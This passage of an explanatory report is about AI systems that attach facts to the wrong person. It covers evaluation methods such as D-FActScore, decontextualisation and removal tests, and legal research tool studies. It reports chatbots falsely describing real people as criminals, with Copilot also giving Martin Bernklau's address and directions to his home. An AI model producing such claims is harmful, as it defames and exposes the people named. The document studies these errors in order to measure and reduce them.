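D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore, repairs the second premise in three steps:

1. **Group the facts by individual.** Two facts belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think that they concern the same person. All the facts about Dick Hanley form one group, because the paragraph reads as one man's life.
2. **Link each group to one real person.** The chosen person is the one whose Wikipedia page supports the largest share of the group's facts.
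3. **Verify each fact against that person's page only.** The score is the number of supported facts in all the groups, divided by the total number of facts.

Hanley's score falls from 100 to 67 percent because no single page supports both the swimming career and the death in 1970. The score for a biography of the historian and explorer John Hemming falls similarly, from 100 percent on FActScore to 71 percent on D-FActScore. The biography begins with the historian's birth in Vancouver, then says he attended the school of a second John Hemming and earned the Oxford physics degree of a third. D-FActScore doesn't lower an answer's score for openly covering several people. A paragraph on Joseph F. Smith that describes a Mormon church president and then, separately, a Pennsylvania politician scores 87 percent on both measures.

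The rater's ignorance of namesakes, a weakness in the AIS procedure, helps in the first step, which is supposed to record the rater's mistaken belief that the answer describes one woman. When two people rated the same biography, they gave the same number of individuals in 90 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Agreement on whether a page supported a fact was lower, at 74 to 85 percent.

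The second step is weaker because it links the answer to whichever person most of the facts fit. Suppose a user asks about the detective, and the answer states that Ana Ruiz is a detective, is a pastry chef, opened a pastry shop, opened it in Leeds and opened it in 2021. Four of these five facts fit the chef, so D-FActScore links the answer to her and gives it 80 percent. It counts "is a detective" as the error, although that is the only fact true of the person the user asked about. An evaluator who knows whom the question concerns should link the answer to that person before scoring it.

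A score that averages over facts also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. The biographies contained about 21 facts each, so adding a stranger's criminal conviction to an otherwise perfect biography would lower its score by only about five points. The automatic version, which replaces the human raters with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, also misses some of the merging that people find. For Llama 2 13B, it measured a gap of 8.9 points, while human raters measured 16.4 on the same paragraphs. It did rank the three models in the same order as the raters.

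D-FActScore's main limitation is that it needs a source in which somebody has already separated the people who share a name. Wikipedia has one page for each Dick Hanley, but the web as a whole isn't organized this way. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student whose name matches one LinkedIn profile and several publication lists. Before checking any claims, an evaluator would have to work out which lists belong to the person in the profile, perhaps by following links from the student's homepage. Bing allegedly failed at this same task when it had to decide which web pages were about Jeffery Battle.

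### Writing the identity into each claim

The other remedy addresses the first premise. Before a claim goes to the checker, a program rewrites it to stand alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. In 2024, Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett proposed "molecular facts", which are claims with just enough detail to be understood alone. Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research, uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguous wording and discards sentences that remain ambiguous.

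In the Ana Ruiz example, this method can catch the error by rewriting "She opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021" as "Detective Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021". Passage 2 describes a pastry chef and doesn't mention police work, so a strict checker should reject the claim. The method doesn't need a page for each person, which makes it more practical than D-FActScore for answers drawn from the web.

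But the rewriting program takes its details from the answer, which has already merged the two women. Suppose the answer reads "Ana Ruiz, a detective, gathered the evidence against Paul Stein. Ana Ruiz also opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021." The second sentence has a full name and looks complete, so a program that adds as little as possible may leave it unchanged, and passage 2 will then support it. Discarding ambiguous sentences doesn't help, because the answer clearly describes one woman. The ambiguity is in the sources, which the rewriting program may never see.

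Even a well-written claim that merges two people can pass the check if the checker receives both passages joined together, as it does when computing citation recall. Checking each passage separately prevents this but also rejects claims that legitimately need two passages.

A strict checker will also reject many true claims, because different pages describe the same person differently. Pham and colleagues point out that a document that calls George Washington a farmer can seem to conflict with one that calls him the first US president, although both describe the same man. If every claim about his farm must include the word "president", a page that describes him only as a farmer supports none of them. The claims are unsupported by definition, since the page doesn't establish that the farmer was president, but an evaluator who sees only "unsupported" can't tell a merged biography from a correct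 one assembled from incomplete pages. Added details can also be wrong themselves. If the answer gives the wrong job title and the program copies it into ten claims, all ten will contain the error.

Decontextualisation therefore helps most when it adds a detail that distinguishes the namesakes and appears in the sources, such as a date of birth or an employer. Choosing such a detail requires knowing that more than one person has the name.

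### True events in a false order

Splitting can lose the order of events as well as people's identities. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test that changes the order of events but keeps the people the same. In its illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts some of the blame to Amy even though each event still happened.

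MontageLie has 1,303 items, each with a source text and a correct summary. The source texts come from television transcripts and books and are up to about 9,900 words long. The language model GPT-4o mini broke each summary into events and wrote false versions with the events in a different order. Zheng and colleagues measured the disorder as the share of event pairs whose order was reversed. Swapping two neighbouring events out of five reverses one of the ten pairs, which gives 0.1. That falls in the hardest of four levels because the false version is almost identical to the true one. People checked 200 of the false versions and found the events themselves intact in at least 98 percent at every level.

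The result for each checker is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Of the existing checkers, GPT-4o mini did best when it judged the whole summary at once, with 64.2 percent, just ahead of the open model Qwen3 32B with 63.5 percent. FActScore, which used the same GPT-4o mini to check each fact separately, got 50.5 percent, so splitting the text removed almost all of the model's modest ability to detect false summaries.

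Zheng and colleagues' measure, DoveScore, checks the separate facts and then compares the order of the confirmed events in the summary and the source. It reached 65.3 percent, 15 points better than FActScore but only one point better than asking the same model about the whole text. Checking one relation between facts leaves the others unchecked. DoveScore does not check whether two events happened to the same person, and D-FActScore would pass a biography that tells one person's life in a misleading order.

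## Giving one person's actions or words to another

A system can attach a fact to the wrong person even when no two people in its sources share a name. A news story about a trial may mention a defendant, a victim, a detective, two lawyers and a judge, and the answer may make a role error, attributing to one of them what another did, suffered or said. Comparing full names can prevent same-name merging but not role errors, because the answer is about the right person and misstates that person's part in the event.

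### The parts of an event

A crime report often involves at least four people: the one who acted, the one whom the act harmed, the one who described it, and the one who wrote the report. All four appear in this invented passage:

> **Passage 3.** By Maya Lind. Paul Stein cheated Olga Brandt out of £40,000, Detective Ana Ruiz told the court.

Each claim below keeps the event and changes only who played which part.

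| Claim in the answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Olga Brandt cheated Paul Stein out of £40,000. | The victim and the offender changed places. |
| Ana Ruiz cheated Olga Brandt out of £40,000. | The speaker became the offender. |
| Maya Lind cheated Olga Brandt out of £40,000. | The reporter became the offender. |
| The court said that Paul Stein cheated Olga Brandt out of £40,000. | The detective's words went to the court. |

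The tracing test finds the source of the first claim only if the reader removes both names. Removing only Brandt's name leaves "someone cheated Paul Stein out of £40,000," which no passage contains, so the claim looks fabricated. The looser search works here because £40,000 is a distinctive detail, whereas a search for "someone attacked someone" would match many unrelated events.

Comparing the wording can't catch the first claim either, because it has exactly the same words as the true one. A later section discusses whether more capable checkers can catch it.

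People named in crime reports without being accused are much more exposed to role errors than others. Most people are never named in a report of a fraud or a killing, but a detective, prosecutor, defence lawyer, judge or court reporter may be named in dozens. A victim or witness may be named in every article about a single crime. A careful reader would learn from these articles that somebody else committed the crime, but a search for a detective's name fills the model's input with accounts of other people's crimes. If the documents are cut into short passages, the account of a crime may also be separated from the sentence that explains the detective's part in the case.

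### A court reporter described as the offender

Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it presented his articles. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot described a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau who was charged with abusing children and wards, had confessed in court and was remorseful. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. All these descriptions were of defendants in cases Bernklau had covered. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

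In a television report that the video platform alugha translated, Bernklau reads out another answer, about a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped and taken hostages. The two different ages in the answers, 54 and 37, suggest that Copilot put his name on descriptions of at least two defendants, although it could also have invented the ages.

Observers disagree about where the material came from. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, blames the training data. He argues that after years of crime reports under Bernklau's byline, the words most strongly associated with the name were about crimes. Bernd Korz, the head of alugha, points out that Copilot combines results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with a language model. Neither cites a log of what Copilot fetched.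 This was a clear role error if Bing returned the trial reports, but if the model worked from training alone, there was no source passage to misread.

Under either explanation, the error could arise because German newspapers often withhold a defendant's name, which may leave the reporter's as the only full name on the page. A model that attaches the crime to a named person would then attach it to Bernklau.

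The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they returned a few days later. Correcting the sources wasn't an option, because the articles were already accurate. heise online observes that even giving the chatbot the original articles wouldn't correct its mistaken inference. Microsoft eventually set up a fixed reply to questions about the case, which explains that Bernklau is innocent, but this doesn't protect other court reporters from the same error.

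Copilot's later answers contained wrong citations rather than misattributions. When a writer asked about Bernklau for The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, the chatbot correctly explained that an AI system had falsely accused him. But its sources included videos about the Nuremberg trials and of the footballer Per Mertesacker singing the national anthem.

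Bernklau also filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges, reasoning that no real person had written the accusations. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reports that Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed.

### An FBI operative described as a murderer

In *Keene v. Google*, a defamation case in a federal court in Illinois, James Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as a murderer. Keene helped the FBI investigate Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatised Keene's story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his amended complaint. The allegations are unproven, and the quotations below come from the complaint itself.

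According to the complaint, Google stated in late May 2025 that Keene "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions" and cited Wikipedia. The complaint alleges the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. In a later answer, Google allegedly said the life sentence was for murdering three women. When somebody asked about Keene's net worth, Google allegedly replied that the name belonged to a criminal, not a celebrity. In June 2026, Google allegedly stated in an AI Overview that he was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina.

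The system most likely gave Keene the fate of Hall, the man he helped investigate. This is an inference, since Bot Mutiny's account doesn't mention Hall, but court and prison records could test it. If Hall is serving life without parole in Butner, a coincidence is hard to believe, because the system would have had to invent both the sentence and the place. The three murders need a separate check, since a system could take a real sentence and make up the crimes. If the prisoner in Butner is a different James Keene, the system merged two people with the same name.

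Other statements in the complaint don't obviously describe Hall. In July 2026 an AI Overview allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer," and in September another allegedly called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin." A third allegedly said he received ten years in prison in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. An evaluator with Google's logs would have to trace each claim separately, because a system can make several kinds of error about the same defendant.

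Google's main defence resembles the one that succeeded against Walters. In a January 2026 brief, it argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's (*Google*, 2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's case go ahead in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, he found that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, which he could not settle on a motion to dismiss. But he treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent in a particular matter, so Keene has to prove actual malice.

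That requirement probably explains the emphasis of the amended complaint, which Keene filed on October 14, 2026. In it, Keene says he sent Google two complaints in the last week of May 2025 and contacted the company again after a further false statement in late June. Google allegedly apologised privately for an "unknown error" by its AI platform, but false statements kept appearing for 17 months. Keene argues that this shows actual malice or reckless disregard for the truth. He seeks at least $2.5 million on the complaint's first page, but a later paragraph puts the demand at "$250.000.000," with full stops instead of commas. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny published its account the day after the filing.

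### Legal research tools that confuse the speaker

Court opinions contain many statements that the court doesn't endorse. A judge may recount the defendant's argument, the prosecution's reply and a lower court's decision before rejecting all three. Someone who reads the opinion for legal advice has to know whose position each statement describes, because only the court's own decision counts as law.

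In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three retrieval-augmented tools sold to lawyers: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, without search, for comparison. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they couldn't later select the ones the tools answered badly. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular time or jurisdiction, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

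Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. It was misgrounded if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it, because the tool misinterpreted the source or the source didn't apply. One hypothetical answer is correct that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues count both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinated. They count refusals and uncited correct answers as incomplete. A fourth expert graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with those grades on 85 percent of the answers.

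A role error draws a false statement from the right source, so the graders would count it as incorrect rather than misgrounded. They assessed grounding only in correct answers, and called an answer "misgrounded" when it attached the wrong source to a true statement.

The table gives the results for the three tools. The last two columns show the share of hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have more than one cause.

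| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Poor retrieval | Reasoning error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% | 47% | 28% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% | 20% | 61% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 21 percent of the time, Westlaw 44 percent and Ask Practical Law AI 45 percent. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of all questions. Retrieval therefore helped but left many errors.

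Westlaw often found relevant documents but misread them, a problem that a better search engine can't fix. Reasoning errors contributed to about 40 of its answers. Only some of those answers confused one speaker with another, and Magesh and colleagues give examples of this confusion but no count.

In one example, Westlaw stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made or owned in the online game Second Life. According to the cited passage, Linden, the defendant, had announced that it would recognise those rights. The tool found the right passage but attributed Linden's action to the court.

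Another answer said that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognised a federal statute as unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this and the appeals court had rejected it, so the tool may have attributed the defendant's view to the court. Magesh and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the tool took a Supreme Court ruling on one part of the statute and attributed it to the appeals court as a ruling on the whole.

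Westlaw also attributed decisions to the courts that had overturned them. It cited the Alaska Supreme Court for the view that patients can't recover damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis without a physical injury, but that was the trial court's view, which the Supreme Court had reversed. It also attributed a decision by a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to a larger group of the same court's judges, who had overruled the panel.

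A user's question can introduce the wrong person. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, possibly because the search matched the name "Luther." The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, which concerned an earlier decision by Judge Ellis. Accepting the user's mistake was uncommon, though. It contributed to 6 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 3 percent of Ask Practical Law AI's and none of Westlaw's.

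Magesh and colleagues consider errors that cite real sources potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader must open and understand the source to notice them. This is especially plausible for role errors. In the *Bragg* example, a lawyer who searched the opinion for "full intellectual property protection" would find the phrase and might stop there.

The first version of the study included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair because Westlaw's tool was the comparable product. The researchers tested that tool in May 2024. Its answers were accurate 42 percent of the time, against 19 percent for Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Length may partly explain the higher hallucination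 rate, because a single false statement was enough to make an answer incorrect and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers chose hard questions to test the companies' claims that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations, so the percentages don't show how often lawyers encounter such errors in daily work.

The tools have also changed since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the results with caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions. LLRX's review of the research finds fairly consistent improvement with each generation of models, but it still gives the 2024 figures for these tools. The current products may well make fewer errors. It is unknown how many of the remaining errors confuse speakers, since even the original study didn't count errors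 of that kind.

### Quotations without their speakers

Misassigned quotations are easier to count, because each quotation has one correct author. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on thousands of quotations. In most of their experiments the models had no sources, so a wrong name there is a failure to recall training data. In one experiment that used retrieval, the researchers gave each model a quotation and the five most similar entries in their collection, each with its author's name. The quotation itself was always among the five. They asked the model to summarise the context in which the quotation was written, without asking for the author.

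Retrieval greatly improved attribution on a set of quotations by Black and White men and women. GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author in 87 percent of its answers without sources, but in only about 4 percent with them. With sources, GLM-5 failed in at most 1.7 percent of cases for any of the four groups of authors. Other models did much worse even when the sources contained the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed in 17 to 18 percent of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick in 15 to 26 percent.

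These figures count both answers that name the wrong author and answers that name no author. Only the first kind is a misattribution, so the figures are upper limits. GLM-5 gave a quotation to the wrong person in at most 1.7 percent of cases, but for Llama 4 Maverick the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter, depending on the group. Leaving the author out may be reasonable when the user hasn't asked for a name.

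Some people were more likely than others to lose credit for their words. Averaged over the models, the failure rate was 4 percentage points lower for White men than for Black women, although the researchers had matched the groups for fame. On a second set, it was 6 points lower for White authors than for Latino and Asian authors. The combined figures don't show how often the credit went to someone else.

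The experiment was also much easier than identifying speakers in a news story, because the author's name stood beside the quotation and the similarity score pointed to the right entry. In a news story, the speaker's name may come two paragraphs after the words, or one person may be quoting another. Berman and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on identifying speakers deals with dialogue in literature, where the model chooses from a fixed list of characters. A court report has no such list, and it may quote a witness who is repeating what the defendant said. Audits of AI answers about the news, discussed later, use more realistic material.

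## Cases between misattribution and fabrication

Copilot may have taken the crimes it attributed to Martin Bernklau from trial reports in its input or from its training. The error is a misattribution in the first case and a fabrication in the second, but readers can't tell which from the answer, so the distinction may not hold.

### Two definitions

The tracing test compares texts, but the definition of misattribution, a claim *built from* genuine source content, is about how the model produced the claim. That makes two definitions:

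- By output, an unsupported claim about a person is a misattribution if a passage the model received supports the same claim about someone else. Otherwise it is a fabrication.
- By origin, the claim is a misattribution if the model took its content from a passage. It is a fabrication if the content came from anywhere else, such as training or a guess.

The origin definition uses the causal condition that Wallat and colleagues set for citations, but extends it to every passage in the input, cited or not.

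The two definitions usually agree. If an answer accuses Ana Ruiz of cheating Olga Brandt out of £40,000, and passage 3 reports that Paul Stein did that, the model almost certainly took the accusation from passage 3. The definitions are more likely to disagree about vague claims. A model might write "police once arrested Ana Ruiz" merely because arrests are common in the texts it learned from. If its input includes fifty crime reports, one of them will very likely mention somebody else's arrest. The definition based on output would then count the claim as a misattribution, even though the model made it up. The more passages a system fetches, the more often this will happen.

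The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the model gets the sum in passage 3 wrong and writes that Ruiz cheated Brandt out of £400,000. No passage describes a fraud of that size, so a strict reader would call the claim a fabrication, even though the model clearly worked from passage 3.

Under the output definition, how many claims count as fabrications also depends on how much inference the reader allows. In *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination*, Aaron Tay (2025) told Google's NotebookLM that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from January 1, 1959, and asked whether Lee was born after January 2 of that year. NotebookLM did not rule this out, but GPT-4o did. An evaluator as literal as NotebookLM would label as fabricated many claims that a more sensible one would accept as supported.

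### The removal test

To find out where a claim came from, an evaluator has to change the model's input. In the removal test, the evaluator takes away the passage that seems to have supplied the claim, regenerates the answer, and sees whether the claim disappears. One attempt isn't enough, because most systems choose their words partly at random. ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters didn't recur the next day, although nobody had changed the input. The evaluator should therefore generate many answers with the passage and many without it:

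removal effect = P(claim | all passages) − P(claim | passage removed)

If the system attributes Stein's conviction to Ruiz in 18 of 20 answers (90%) with passage 1 and in 2 of 20 (10%) without it, the effect of the passage is 80 percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan show that the citation rate after an edit can mislead without the unedited runs for comparison. In one part of their experiment, they selected passages that an answer already cited for another sentence and added words to them. The model cited 79 to 90 percent of these passages after the edit, down from 100 percent before it. Without the earlier figure, the added words could seem to have had a large effect in getting the passages cited.

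If the model still makes the claim after the evaluator removes the passage, the passage may still have been the source. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model that loses its evidence may rely on other evidence or on its memory. The other evidence may even be the same text. Under OpenAI's default settings, neighbouring passages overlap by half, so the removed sentence probably also appears in the next passage, and the evaluator has to remove every copy.

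If the claim disappears, the model may have stopped answering, which removes false claims of any origin. Khan and Bhuyan instructed their four models to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient, and the models gave that reply on 15 to 52 percent of questions, depending on the model. The passage may also have supplied only the topic, since a model is unlikely to invent a fraud when it hasn't just read about one.

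Changing a detail in the passage is more informative than removing the passage. If the evaluator replaces "fraud" with "arson" in passage 1 and the model writes that a court convicted Ruiz of arson, the content must have come from the passage. If the model still writes "fraud", the content came from another source.

Both versions measure how the system tends to behave, so neither can establish what happened on a particular occasion. Only someone who controls the system's input can run them. Bernklau couldn't have, and even Microsoft would have needed the same model and passages. Researchers can control the input more easily in the laboratory, and the next section describes a clinical experiment that removed evidence.

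### Why the citation doesn't settle it

A model may cite a passage only because its words match a claim, even if the claim didn't come from that passage. To see how often this happens, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used questions from real users that Wikipedia could answer. After each answer, they took a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of an irrelevant document, and ran the question again. The added phrase isn't evidence for any claim, so the model shouldn't cite that document.

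When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57 percent for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55 percent for documents that it had cited for something else. The original phrase reappeared in only 63 to 70 percent of the new answers.

Khan and Bhuyan got a similar figure for unrelated passages on the same question set, 11 percent, but only 14 percent for relevant uncited ones. They used a much smaller model, added four words at a time and scored the answers differently, so the cause of the gap is unclear. On questions about ordinary web texts, their figure fell to 3 percent. The rate evidently varies a good deal, and 57 percent is at the high end.

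The experiments show that a citation is weak evidence of where a claim came from. If an answer states that a court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud and cites passage 1, the model may have misread passage 1, or it may have invented the conviction and then cited the passage that contained "Ana Ruiz", "court" and "convicted". A citation that moves doesn't prove that the claim came from memory, however, because the original passage was usually still in the input, and the model could have drawn the claim from it and then cited a different one.

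A correct claim with the wrong citation, which Magesh and colleagues call "misgrounded", is neither a misattribution nor a fabrication. It will look like a fabrication to an evaluator who checks only the cited passage.

### An allegation reported as a ruling

Sergii Grybniak founded Opporty, an online marketplace for small businesses. In January 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company over a sale of crypto tokens that had raised about $600,000. The SEC's *Sergii "Sergey" Grybniak and Opporty International, Inc* (2025), a notice about the outcome, lists two kinds of accusation, that they hadn't registered the sale and that they had deceived buyers, for example by exaggerating the number of users and describing the sale as "SEC regulated".

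In September 2024 a federal court found that the defendants had broken the registration rules, but it didn't find that they had committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that the court refused to decide the fraud allegations without a trial because the two sides genuinely disputed the facts, and that the parties then settled. Grybniak accepted a final judgment and a $100,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

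He has since sued Google and X over answers from their AI products. According to Google's answer, court rulings had held him responsible for "material misrepresentations" and deceptive conduct. The answer from X's chatbot Grok allegedly stated that he had committed securities fraud, according to the SEC and a federal court ruling. To Volokh, Grok's answer seems right about the SEC but wrong about the court.

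These answers, if the systems produced them, were about the right man and the right case, so they did not attribute someone else's fraud to him. Nor did the systems invent the subject of fraud, since the SEC had accused him of it. But the tracing test, which judges the output, would wrongly class the claim as a fabrication. Without the name, the claim is that a court ruled that someone had committed securities fraud, and the SEC's notice reports no such ruling about anybody. The claim very probably came from reports of the case. Claims that are about the right person but say more than the source does need a separate category, overstatement.

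Overstatement overlaps with role error, because Grok's alleged answer also attributes the SEC's accusation to the court, much as Westlaw attributed Linden's announcement to the court in the *Bragg* example. The two errors differ in how they can be corrected. "A court ruled that Grybniak committed fraud" could be corrected by changing who made the statement. "Grybniak committed fraud" has no speaker to change, so the correction has to weaken the claim itself, to "the SEC alleged that Grybniak committed fraud". Both sentences do Grybniak the same damage, so there is good reason to count both as overstatements when assessing how an answer affects him.

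The notice makes the mistake easy to make. Its headline refers to a final judgment for an "Unregistered and Misleading ICO" (initial sale of crypto tokens), although the court had ruled only on registration. The judgment also bars Grybniak from violating two provisions against misleading investors. He argues that those provisions cover mere negligence and don't establish intent to defraud. If he is right, the answer about "material misrepresentations" is closer to the record than the one about securities fraud, but seeing that takes some legal knowledge.

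Systems overstate ordinary research in the same way. Tay gave several AI research tools an abstract about how many gender-related concepts appear in search results, then asked whether the search method favoured papers by male authors. Most answered yes, although the study hadn't looked at authors.

### Errors made without any documents

In 2023 ChatGPT described Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood had worked for the subsidiary, but he was the one who alerted the authorities. His lawyers threatened OpenAI with a defamation suit.

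ChatGPT answered from its training, without a source passage, so the accusation is a fabrication by either definition. Yet it has the same form as a role error, since the scandal was real and Hood was part of the story, but the answer gave him a different role. If the training texts counted as sources, this would be a clear misattribution. A practical reason not to count them is that nobody outside the company can search them. Also, in a large enough collection somebody will have done almost anything, so hardly any accusation would still be classed as a fabrication.

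The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, is harder to classify. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. All of that was false. But according to the privacy group noyb, which filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority in 2025, the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

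An evaluator can't give that answer a single label. The home town is true but unsupported, and the murders are fabricated. ChatGPT may have adapted them from a real crime in its training texts, but unlike in Hood's case, no known event would explain them. The correct details probably did harm too, because they would have let anyone who knew Holmen recognise him.

### True statements that mislead together

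A system can also mislead readers about a person when its sources support every claim it makes. The sentence "Ana Ruiz appeared in court in a £40,000 fraud case" follows from passage 3, where she testifies as a detective, but most people who read it alone will take her for the defendant.

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, measured a similar problem in answers about health. They ran 178 searches on Google's AI Overviews and on Perplexity, an AI search engine, then had GPT-4o classify the answers and spot-checked the results. Some of the searches concerned 13 diagnoses whose existence or validity doctors dispute. When the researchers entered only the name of the diagnosis, every answer mentioned the dispute. When they searched for its symptoms, 56 percent of Google's answers and 69 percent of Perplexity's mentioned it.

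Other searches concerned the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4 percent of Google's answers and 5 percent of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often complications occur, and few mentioned the benefits, even where the sources emphasised them. The wording of a question also changed which pages the systems cited. When the researchers asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, the two answers cited mostly different pages, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity.

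The study covers only thirteen diagnoses and includes no questions about people, but a similar problem could arise with them. Someone who asks what crimes Ana Ruiz is connected with probably assumes she committed some, and a system that takes the question literally could list the frauds she investigated. That list would pass both the tracing test and the removal test. To catch the problem, an evaluator would have to notice that the answer left out the word "detective", which appears beside her name in the passage.

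### How other classifications sort these errors

Researchers classified errors by their relation to a source before chatbots could search the web. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called an error an intrinsic hallucination if the summary misrepresented information in the article, and an extrinsic one if it added something a reader couldn't infer from the article. In one example, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. A system summarised this as "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate", which wrongly combines details that all appear in the article.

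Maynez and colleagues applied an output definition in practice, because their annotators saw only the article and the summary, although they say they categorise errors by "information source", which sounds like an origin definition.

Intrinsic hallucination is also broader than misattribution, and it can include true statements. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has committed an intrinsic hallucination by this standard. Annotators found extrinsic hallucinations, which add outside information, in 73 percent of the BBC's own summaries, more than in those of any of the four systems. However, over 90 percent of the systems' additions were wrong.

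Later writers define the terms differently. Tay notes that definitions vary, but that "intrinsic" generally means that an answer contradicts its source and "extrinsic" that the source can't confirm it. Under these definitions, most misattributions move from intrinsic to extrinsic. For example, Passage 1 reports Stein's conviction but doesn't state that Ruiz has none, so it doesn't contradict the claim that a court convicted Ruiz.

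Two newer schemes are more detailed. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of error by the stage that causes them, from splitting up documents to writing the answer. "Fabricated content" has no basis in the retrieved passages, such as a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient whose hospital record describes him as generally healthy. "Misinterpretation" is the misuse of a passage. In the paper's example, a system was asked about the sentences of two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz. It correctly gave Ward's sentence as four years, but for Ruiz it reported a right to appeal instead of the five-year sentence. The researchers attribute this to combining facts about the two defendants. "Parametric overreliance" covers answers that draw on training instead of the documents.

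*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines 11 types, some relative to the input and others to the real world. The table applies the schemes to three errors.

| Scheme | A fine that no passage mentions | Stein's conviction given to Ruiz | An allegation reported as a ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms used here | Fabrication | Misattribution | Overstatement |
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
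| Common later usage | Extrinsic | Usually extrinsic | Depends on the passage |
| Leung and colleagues | Fabricated content | Misinterpretation | Misinterpretation |
| Xu and colleagues | Baseless information | Baseless information or contradiction with input | Baseless information or contradiction with input |

None of the schemes has a category only for confusing one person with another. The closest is "factual inference error" in Xu and colleagues' scheme, which covers confusing individuals but also confusing dates, omitting key details and reversing cause and effect. They trained a model to recognise all 11 types, and it classified 83 percent of test items correctly, but factual inference errors were among its weakest classes. Its F1 score for them, which combines the share of these errors it found with the share of its detections that were right, was 27 out of 100, and it often labelled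 them as no error. The researchers blame gaps in the model's world knowledge, so it might do better if given the relevant document.

### One category or two

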